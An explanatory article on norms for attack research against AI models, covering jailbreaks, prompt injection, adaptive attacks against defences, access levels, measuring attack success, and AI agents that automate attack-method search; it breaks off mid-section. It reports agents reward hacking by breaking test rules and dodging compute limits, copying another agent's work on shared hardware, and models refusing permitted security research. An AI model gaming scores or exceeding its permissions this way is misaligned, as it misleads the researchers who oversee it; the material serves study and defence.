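# Dual-use norms for attack research on AI models and for the AI assistants that help with it

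## Attack research on AI models and what access to internals adds

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly code and commands to other software, in reply to an input. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Most developers add safeguards by training the model further to decline certain requests and by using filters to check what users send and what the model sends back. Offensive research builds attacks on these systems to learn how they fail. Most of the literature covers two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input or a change to the model that makes it give help its safeguards should block, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a file, which the model then follows against the user's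 wishes.

The same finding from attack research can help a developer repair a safeguard and a criminal get past it. Universities, conferences and AI companies therefore have norms on how to contain the experiments, what to publish and whom to warn. These norms now also cover AI assistants, the language models that write much of the attack code. Most of the norms depend on how much of the model a researcher can see and whether anyone can repair a flaw once it is public.

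### Why researchers attack models

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept at least two reasons for doing this research, which are to study weaknesses in systems that people use and to advance the science of how models fail under attack. They want researchers to state their reason in each paper because the standards differ. A demonstration against a real product can be worth having even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, while a scientific claim needs a problem narrow enough to measure.

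The practical case for attack research rests on how badly defences do against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero. The team attacked each defence adaptively, meaning they chose and tuned the attack to suit the defence's design, and they searched extensively. Success rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two of them try to keep a model on its user's task by marking or repeating the trusted instructions. Against these two, the success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of known attacks but above 95% for an adaptive search. The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every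 scenario where the fixed set had failed.

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on some earlier system. A developer can block all of them without making the model much harder to attack, because a skilled attacker can devise new ones. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later paper from the defenders' side, found the same effect in a milder form when it compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of existing defences. On one small open model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. How much fixed attacks overstate a defence's strength therefore varies a good deal with the model and the attacker's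 effort. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures cannot be used to rank the 12 defences. They tested only whether a determined attacker could break each one, not how much effort that took, so a defence that fails against an extensive search may still stop a casual user.

### What "dual-use" means

The older definition of "dual-use" comes from export control, where the European Union applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces how regulators extended this idea to software for breaking into computers, which put such software on the same control lists as conventional weapons.

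In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found that the civilian/military distinction fits only a few projects in language technology. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts whose makers had no harmful intent. This definition covers a fraudster who runs a jailbreak, a case where the older distinction is little help because the fraudster is a civilian. The researchers deliberately exclude unintended damage, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, and work whose primary use is already harmful.

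That last exclusion is hard to apply to attack research. An attack exists to defeat a safeguard, and a critic could say that this is its primary use. The usual answer is that its makers built it to test the safeguard. This brings the attack back under the definition, but it relies on an intention that nobody can determine from the code. A more workable approach for norms on attack research is to call something dual-use if people can use it for both protection and harm, and then to ask who could do what with it.

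Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed researchers in the field in the spring of 2022. Of the 48 respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent dual use. The sample is small, almost entirely European and North American, and predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

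### Four kinds of access

Researchers describe access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only, white-box access means the full internals, and grey-box access covers what lies between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms for AI, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on its definitions. Papers still classify some kinds of access differently. Nasr and colleagues class output probabilities as black-box information, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Ordinary fine-tuning is white-box in the 2024 paper and grey-box in the 2026 one. Because the labels vary, it is safer to ask what a researcher could see and change.

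A researcher with access only to a model's **inputs and outputs** can send requests, read replies and count failures. Anyone with an account on a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's computers) has this access, and the outside evaluators that companies invite in before a release often have little more. Charnock and colleagues note that two such evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can make this access more informative without exposing the model's internals, for instance by switching off the filters or supplying a version without refusal training.

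A black-box finding shows how the whole system behaves, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about the actual product. A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed search proves much less, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover and the researcher cannot tell whether a filter or the model's own training stopped the request. Rando and colleagues add that providers update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the experiment.

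**Output probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. These probabilities distinguish a refusal that was almost certain from one that was only slightly more likely than the alternative, which the text alone can't do. They let a researcher estimate the chance of refusal more precisely from fewer queries, and they also show an attacker whether an attempt came close. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but the provider of a hosted model decides whether to share them. Charnock and colleagues cite work that inferred details of a model's size and architecture from these probabilities, which gives providers a commercial reason for caution.

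Activations are the values a model computes while it runs. A gradient measures how an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. With both, a researcher can look for where in the model a behaviour arises and can guide a search for failures. The developer's staff and anyone who has downloaded the weights have this access. Outside evaluators of closed models seldom get it, although Casper, Ezell and their co-authors describe an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators run their analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

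White-box work can reveal the cause of a problem when black-box work finds only a symptom, and it can expose behaviour that queries missed. Surviving a white-box attack is also stronger evidence for a defence than surviving queries. But gradients have helped less than one might expect in finding attack inputs for text. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, and small changes of wording have large and unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues called gradient methods for text unreliable in 2025 and recommended methods that work on the text directly. Rando and colleagues found that human attackers still outperformed automated ones. Both judgements date from last year, and automated search is changing quickly.

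Anyone with an open-weight model and suitable hardware can change its weights by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and describes fine-tuning as relatively inexpensive. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of models they host.

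Researchers change a model's weights to find out which abilities remain despite refusal training. This estimates the worst case after an open release, but it doesn't show that a user of a hosted model, who can't change the weights, could reach the same abilities. Rando and colleagues explain that changing the weights counts as an attack on a language model because an attacker who wants harmful information doesn't mind if the altered copy becomes worse at everything else. The same attack on an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone can ruin their own copy.

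Academic researchers get the deepest access to models that are not quite the best. Rescorla, writing in July 2026, says that the most capable models are all closed, and names DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the good open ones. He says the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have historically lagged by roughly six months to a year.

### Why open weights cannot be patched

When a flaw turns up in a hosted model, the developer can change the model for all its users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model,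 which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, but copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. A repair reaches only downstream users who choose to install it. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases the open-weight GLM models, so the concern is not limited to companies that keep their weights secret.

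External filters don't help much either, because they run on the user's own machine and the user can switch them off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. Developers can try to build protection into the weights instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from the training data, reasoning that a model cannot easily reproduce what it never learned. This approach has had successes on biological topics, though Casper, O'Brien and their co-authors also cite a case in which one version of it did not work. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. They count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

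The largest open models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Downloaded weights also don't change, which lets another laboratory rerun an experiment on exactly the same model. But researchers usually tell the developer about an attack first and publish after a delay so that the developer can fix the problem, and this is only partly possible once the weights are in circulation.

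### When an attack works on another model

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) applies the term even when the two models differ in architecture or training data. Sometimes the same input works unchanged on the second model. In other cases that input fails, but rerunning the method that produced it against the second model finds a new input that succeeds.

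Evidence is mixed on whether attack inputs built for one model work unchanged on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on an open Qwen model and tested them on other models. Several open models were fairly vulnerable, but the average success rate on the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only about 21%, perhaps because of filtering around the model as well as differences in its training. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports several attacks that did better on average on the second model than on the one they were built for.

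An attack's form also affects whether it transfers to other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on a model's input can transfer where attacks on its internal representations fail. Two models can take the same sentence as input, but a change to one model's internal values may not have the same effect in another.

A university experiment on an open model can therefore have consequences for a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers watch for it. The age or size of the model tested doesn't settle whether an attack poses this risk, and a figure of 21% is neither harmless nor a general break. Defenders can also use transfer. The paper on draft models studies whether a small model's reaction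 to a prompt can give early warning of a jailbreak aimed at a larger one.

A tool that locates a safety behaviour inside a model may also help someone weaken that behaviour. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes such techniques as inherently dual-use.

### What an attack project produces

"Releasing an attack" can mean releasing several different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the method that generates attacks, the individual attack it generates, and the model's response. Some projects change a model's weights instead of its inputs, so the modified model belongs on the list too.

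| Product | What it is | What someone still needs to misuse it | What the developer can do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | A general way of producing attacks, often as code | Skill, computing time and a model to attack | Test and train against it; other models may remain exposed |
| Attack input | One particular text, image or file | Access to a model on which it works | Block it on a hosted model; it keeps working on old downloaded copies |
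| Modified model | Weights with a safeguard removed or weakened | Hardware to run it | Ask hosting sites to remove it; existing copies remain |
| Harmful output | The text or code that the model produced | Whatever the content itself calls for | Nothing, since the content no longer depends on the model |

A method is the hardest to use but tends to stay useful longest, because it can produce new inputs after a developer has blocked the old ones. It is also what other researchers most need to test a new defence properly. An input is easy to use but often stops working soon. Once a modified model is released, its users don't need to attack anything themselves. Tse and colleagues observe that a single modification can give a large number of users a model with compromised safeguards. The risk of a harmful output depends entirely on its content. A correct answer to a dangerous question remains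 dangerous even after the developer repairs the model, but a vague or wrong answer endangers nobody.

Researchers can publish some of these products without the others. A paper can explain a method in general terms and describe its results while withholding the inputs that worked. It can also show that the model gave certain answers without printing them.

### What an attack success rate measures

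The number that most papers put forward is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Suppose an attack succeeds in 32 of 40 attempts. The rate is 32/40, or 80%. Forty attempts are a small sample, though, and a fresh forty would probably give a different figure. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. With a measured rate p, a number of attempts n and z = 1.96, its midpoint is

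(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

and it extends on either side by

z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

For 32 successes in 40 attempts, the midpoint is about 77% and the margin about 12 points, so the interval runs from about 65% to 90%. If the same attack succeeds in 19 of 40 attempts on a second model, the rate is 47.5% and the interval runs from about 33% to 63%. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Forty attempts are too few to justify reporting either rate to a decimal place. With 320 successes in 400 attempts, the first interval would shrink to about 76–84%.

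The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Eight tries at each of five requests also make 40 attempts, but they give much less information about requests in general.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much two success rates can differ for other reasons. They re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher-scoring method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In their own test on a smaller model of the same family, repeating plain requests 50 times produced a success rate of 83%, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak. The two figures came from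 different judging systems, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks owe much of their score to repeated attempts.

The judge, usually another language model that decides whether each attempt succeeded, is a further source of error. In a simple case

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − true rate)).

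Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the same judge scores both. If the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate will be 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the measured rate will be 46%. The second system will look a good deal safer, even though the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

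A high rate may also reflect requests that were never dangerous. In one widely used set of supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

Even a well-measured success rate leaves out most of what determines how dangerous an attack is: its cost, the skill it requires, whether it gets through a real product's filters and, most importantly, whether the output would help anyone do harm. Rando and colleagues point out that many judging systems count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that people without expert knowledge have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would produce a working bomb.

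## What AI assistants do in attack research

Someone who attacks an AI model has to choose a target, think of a way it might fail, write code to test the idea, run the experiments and judge the results. In 2023 an assistant could do the coding if an expert told it what to write. By 2026 agents were also proposing methods and running experiments, sometimes for a hundred rounds or more. Researchers supplied the starting material and the score, and stepped in when something went wrong.

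### Writing code to a researcher's plan

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) documents an early case in detail. AI-Guardian, which had just appeared at a leading security conference, was meant to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. AI-Guardian changes each incoming image in a secret way before classifying it. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to break into the server to learn the secret.

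Carlini, who worked at Google DeepMind, realised that AI-Guardian's answers to ordinary queries revealed its secret. He described each stage of the attack to GPT-4 in plain language, and GPT-4 wrote the code. The attack cut the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The paper also reports a 92% success rate and a classifier accuracy of 0%. These figures are probably consistent, because the attack was designed to produce one particular wrong label per image and did so 92% of the time. The classifier gave the remaining 8% of images other wrong labels. AI-Guardian's designers agreed that the attack worked.

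Carlini writes that GPT-4 produced all the code, though he also mentions fixing simple bugs by hand when that was quicker. All the ideas were his. His appendix reproduces the whole conversation, in which several attempts fail because he had asked for something that could not work. GPT-4 wrote running code for those attempts too. It never asked him to clarify an unclear instruction, and it repeated mistakes he had already corrected.

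He had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself. He compared the experience with advising four undergraduates who were new to the field on an earlier project. GPT-4 did not need to be taught the standard attacks and returned each piece of code in under a minute, but only the students learned from their mistakes. He calls this comparison anecdotal. He had picked AI-Guardian partly because he thought it obviously insecure, and breaking it took no new ideas. The case shows that an expert could delegate the programming to GPT-4 in 2023. It is weak evidence that a novice could have managed the same attack, because the expert had to supply the plan and recognise when the code was wrong.

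### Breaking defences without an expert at each step

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this kind of work without an expert guiding each attack. The defences it uses, all against adversarial images, are either real research code or published defences that the makers of a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of those in research code.

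*Claudini* (2026), a study described below, cites lower figures for the same benchmark, 75% for exercises and 21% for real defences. These come from an earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), and each is for a different agent.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
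| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble | 87% | 37% |

An ensemble normally gets credit for every defence that at least one member breaks, so its score reflects several attempts more than the ability of any single agent. The table also shows that the exercises predict performance on real code poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

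The earlier version explains where agents got stuck. It covers 51 real implementations and 24 exercises, and counts a defence as broken if the attack brings the classifier's accuracy below half its normal level. General-purpose coding agents broke none of them. The researchers then built a specialised agent that followed the four stages a human expert would: run the defence, get usable gradients from it, check that the gradients point towards a successful attack, and build the full attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31, got usable gradients from 22, passed the gradient check on 13 and broke 11.

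One agent failed on 20 defences before it could start the attack, because it could not get someone else's code to run in the required form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a machine-learning library, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Showing an agent the paper that described a defence did not help. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

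The researchers no longer proposed an attack for each defence, but they planned the stages, found the defences and spent hours getting each one to run. They warn that a success in the benchmark does not definitively show that a particular defence is broken, because they may have set some of them up badly. The 37% is a poor estimate of what an agent could do now, because the agents all date from 2025 or before and the obstacles were largely in software engineering, where agents have improved fast.

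### Autoresearch

In those experiments, agents applied known kinds of attack to new targets. In autoresearch, the agent goes further and looks for better methods. It proposes a method, writes it as code, tests it, reads the score and tries again. The name comes from a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. In that project, a coding agent repeatedly modified the program that trains a small language model and used the results to choose its next change.

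The approach needs a score that a computer can calculate without human judgement, and attack research often has one. A program can check whether an altered image fooled a classifier or whether a model produced a given text.

*Claudini* applied autoresearch to white-box attacks on language models. The team came from MATS (a research training programme), Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen. Its agents wrote search algorithms that produced the attack inputs, rather than writing jailbreaks or injected instructions themselves. In the earlier table of research products, the agents' output corresponds to the attack method.

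Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team also tried GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Each agent normally began with a library of 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, including working code and results. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new method or changed an old one, submitted it to a computing cluster and examined the outcome. Every method had a fixed compute budget, so an agent could not win by searching for longer.

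The agents' goal was to lower a number called the loss. For one target text it is

loss = −log(probability that the model produces the target text).

A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the text. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 89%, and a loss of 2.12 to about 12%. The paper's definition adds the token losses, but its algorithms average them, so these probabilities may refer to the average token rather than the whole text. The loss is only a proxy for success, but it is useful to an agent because it improves measurably long before an attack succeeds.

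Both a university laboratory and a modestly funded attacker could afford these runs. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, which cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, the tool that ran the two Chinese models. Hardware cost more, since each run occupied five data-centre GPUs. One GPT-5.5 run used 260 million tokens and averaged about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for a hundred experiments.

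The paper, including its appendices, reports no refusals by any of the four agents, but some may have occurred, because the team doesn't say that it counted them. The standing instructions may have made refusal less likely, since they describe the agent as an automated researcher who designs optimisation methods and are mostly about files, benchmarks and scores. Even if an assistant accepts such work, that doesn't show that it should or that its provider permits it.

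### What the agents achieved

In one of the team's two tasks, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. Developers can place it in front of another model as a filter. The agent developed its methods using a single harmful request, and the team then tested them on 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

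The best method from the agent got 80% of the requests past the filter, and the best earlier method got 47.5%. These are the rates from the earlier worked example (32 and 19 of 40), so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain. Several details of the comparison matter:

- **What counts as success.** An attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful request as safe. The test did not include a second model that would go on to answer the request, so 80% is not a rate of dangerous answers.
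- **Choosing the winner.** The team reported whichever version from each run did best on the 40 test requests. This tends to flatter the result, though the best of the 33 earlier methods benefits in a similar way.
- **Tuning.** Agents spent many rounds adjusting the numerical settings of their methods. The paper describes comparable tuning of the earlier methods only for the other task, so some of the gap here may come from tuning.

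The team ran this search twice to see whether the result was stable, and the second agent could not see the first agent's work. The two runs produced quite different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%. Some of the paper's figures for the 75% run conflict. The main text describes two runs of 100 iterations each, but the appendix lists 189 versions for this run. The appendix also gives that run's best method a success rate of 40%, not 75%. If 40% were correct, the run would not have beaten the best earlier method. The other run's 80% result doesn't depend on this figure.

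The other task tested whether the agent's methods would work on models they weren't designed for. The agent had to make three small open models produce target sequences of random tokens. These targets have no meaning, so a method can't succeed by exploiting a model's tendency to answer certain questions in certain ways. The team then tried the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The injected text had to make the model print one harmless word instead of doing what its user asked.

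The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each succeeded in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method reached 82% after a standard optimisation program tuned its settings. With 50 cases, the 95% intervals are about 93–100% and 69–90%. The tuning program ran 100 trials on each of 25 older methods, while the Claude run consisted of 100 experiments in total, so the agent's better result didn't come from making more attempts. On a smaller version of the same hardened model, the Kimi method succeeded in 92% of cases and the Claude method in 84%.

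The team reused the algorithm on the hardened model, running it again with full access to that model's gradients to produce new attack inputs. Outsiders lack that access to a closed model, and the team reports no attempt to use the finished inputs against one, so the study does not establish how much danger the new methods pose to closed models.

In tests with random targets on five models, the two best agent-designed methods had an average loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned older method. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the three models in the original search, they did worse than a tuned version of an older method, with losses of 4.17 and 4.49 against 3.05.

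### What the gains came from

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. In the filter task, for example, Claude merged two existing algorithms early in one run and based its later versions on the result. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again. The team reports that it saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

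The team suspects that the experimental design is partly to blame. An agent had to run a complete attack every time it needed feedback, while a human researcher would try half-formed ideas and look closely at why something failed. The team therefore considers its results a lower bound on what research agents can do. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Two of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same algorithm with different settings. The algorithm may be especially good, or both agents may have settled on the most obvious combination in the library.

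To measure the library's contribution, the team repeated the random-target task with only one older method as a starting point. Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 with all 33 methods and their results to 2.12 with just the one, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents could still use the internet. Claude found one relevant published method online and downloaded a small model that the method needed, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the method it had been given. The comparison covers one task and a few runs, so the exact numbers may not generalise, but the gap is large for both agents.

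These results complicate the idea that agents are automating attack research, because the agents extended years of human work that someone had already collected, converted to a common format and scored. Finding a paper online helped them much less. A well-organised public library of attacks therefore helps an agent more than the same attacks scattered across dozens of papers, and it helps both defenders and attackers. This affects what researchers should release, including the Claudini team, which published its own methods and code.

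The comparison between agents matters more directly to providers because Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude on held-out random targets. Its best method had a loss of 0.24, against Claude's 0.26. Claude did better on the development targets, with 0.12 against 0.28, but results varied too much between targets for either difference to mean much. GPT-5.5 also beat the tuned older methods on the development targets, but by a much smaller margin. GLM-5.1, which is also open-weight, beat only the untuned versions of the older methods.

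If an open-weight model can do this work about as well as a leading closed one, a closed provider that refuses to help won't prevent it, because a determined attacker can use the open model instead. A refusal might still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large open model, but it would also cause legitimate researchers some inconvenience. The evidence comes from one task, which had a large library and a clear score, so it does not show that open models match closed ones at less structured research.

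### When agents gamed the score

In one of the two runs against the filter, Claude stopped finding real improvements at around version 95 and began raising its score by breaking the rules of the test. It made the attack input longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and evaded the compute limit by starting each new search from the best result of the one before. About half of the run's 189 versions came after this change. The loss on the development request dropped from about 1.2 to 0.03, but performance on held-out requests did not improve to match. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure.

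GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts at the random-target task. The input was longer than the text that the model under attack had to produce, so the agent included that text in the input. This broke no rule, but it provided no insight into attack algorithms. The shortcut achieved the lowest loss of any method in the comparison, but it did worse than the tuned older methods on the hardened model. The researchers told the agent not to pursue the shortcut and left it out of their main results.

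In another incident, during the test with the reduced library, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude run was using the same GPUs, looked at Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from a point before the copying. If they had missed it, they would have credited GPT-5.5 with Claude's ideas and understated the importance of the library. The agents had unrestricted permissions on the cluster, so this was a failure of containment as well as a threat to the measurement.

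"Autonomous" describes individual rounds of *Claudini* better than the project as a whole. The paper presents the loop as running without a human in it, but people chose the targets, prepared the library, defined the score and held back the test cases. They also moved the agent to a different model each time progress stalled, which the paper describes as a way to encourage methods that generalise. An expert no longer had to think of each improvement, but people still had to separate real gains from false ones after the runs, which required knowing what a suspicious improvement looked like.

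Held-out tests caught much of the gaming here because the tricks worked only on the development target. They would help less against an agent that could see the test cases or change the scoring program. A low loss or a long list of successful versions is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also checked how the agent got those results.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

Autoresearch also works without access to a model's internals, although the algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite a program that produces jailbreaks using only the target's replies. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, supplied nine known techniques, the categories of harm and the scoring system. On models not used in the search, the resulting attacks succeeded on average 17.0 percentage points more often than the strongest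 existing set. The project cost $116, took about 15.4 hours and used none of the researchers' own GPUs.

The researchers also varied how much of the program the agent could change. Over the last 13 of 30 rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could adjust only numbers, 64% when it could also add techniques written as text, and 79% when it could rewrite the program freely. All three versions attacked the same model from the same starting point. Freedom to write code helped, but each of the eight new components the unrestricted agent wrote combined two or more of the original techniques. The Claudini team found the same kind of recombination.

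The most important human contribution was probably the scoring rubric. At first, the three language models that served as judges used a published rubric that often counted a reply as harmful just because it discussed a harmful topic. Gautam and colleagues compared the verdicts with 1,100 examples labelled by people and wrote a stricter rubric. The share of replies scored as successes that really were successes rose from 66.5% to 91.3%. With the original rubric, the agent would have spent its rounds learning to produce many replies that only looked dangerous.

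In a later study, *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 searched for weaknesses in coding agents that can change files and run commands. Before writing each attack, the searching agent had to state why the attack should work and what result would prove that explanation wrong. It kept an explanation only after confirming it repeatedly. Humans set the scenarios, divided them into search and test cases, and decided how much confirmation was enough.

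On test cases that allowed only one attempt each, this approach succeeded 47.0% of the time. The best rival search method, an adapted version of the program from Gautam and colleagues with a different model doing the search, succeeded 32.8% of the time. Replaying attacks that the makers of the test scenarios had already published, with no search, succeeded about 37% of the time on average, so the agent's advantage over existing human work was smaller than its advantage over other automated systems. In one of the three sets of scenarios, the published attacks did slightly better than the new method.

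Mao and colleagues also found that success during the search was a poor predictor of success on the test cases. When they removed a second agent that criticised the explanations and looked for reward hacking, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.00% to 72.46%, but success on the test cases fell by 17.78 percentage points. Another agent can evidently do part of the checking that people did in *Claudini*, although people still chose the rule for deciding whether that agent's work counted as an improvement.

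More recent work still depends on earlier methods. *RedEvoAgent* (August 2026) describes an agent that records which attack tools worked and uses that record in later attacks. The agent outperformed the strongest single tool and earlier automated systems, and the record remained useful when a different model became the attacker. The agent's performance still depended on how strong and varied the supplied tools were.

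## When an AI assistant will help build an attack

Whether an AI assistant will help with offensive research depends on its provider's usage policy, the model's training to refuse some requests, and separate filters on what users send and receive, which the provider may relax for accounts it has checked. These can conflict, as when a filter blocks an experiment that the policy permits. Claudini reports no refusals from any of its four agents, but people doing ordinary security work have complained of many.

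### What the usage policies permit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers attacks on software and attacks on Anthropic's own models separately. Its section on computers and networks bans writing malware and exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission. It exempts "security research, testing, or tool development conducted on systems you own or operate", work the owner has authorised, and work within the rules of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

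The policy's ban on attacking Claude comes later, under platform abuse. Users may not bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and the policy gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The security exemption applies only to its own section, so even a researcher who harms nobody needs permission to jailbreak Claude.

The policy is less clear about using Claude to attack a different model. The Claudini team ran downloaded open-weight models on a computing cluster, which is a fairly good fit for the exemption for systems a user operates, although Anthropic evidently had conventional computer systems in mind. Another company's hosted model is a harder case because a separate clause bans circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" and contains no exemption for research. A researcher with that company's permission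 could argue that the test circumvents nothing, but the policy doesn't settle the point. The policy also bans training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation, which could affect a project that fine-tunes an attacking model on text Claude wrote.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* also separated the two kinds of attack. It banned breaking into other people's systems in one item, and "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in two others. The ban on unsolicited testing did not cover tests that OpenAI had asked for. A later version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), takes effect on November 20, 2026, so a research group should check the wording in force when its project begins.

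### When the model itself refuses

Training can lead a model to refuse work that no policy forbids. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came across such refusals while checking whether models would quietly sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the inside of an AI company, where they gave four models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, research tasks such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

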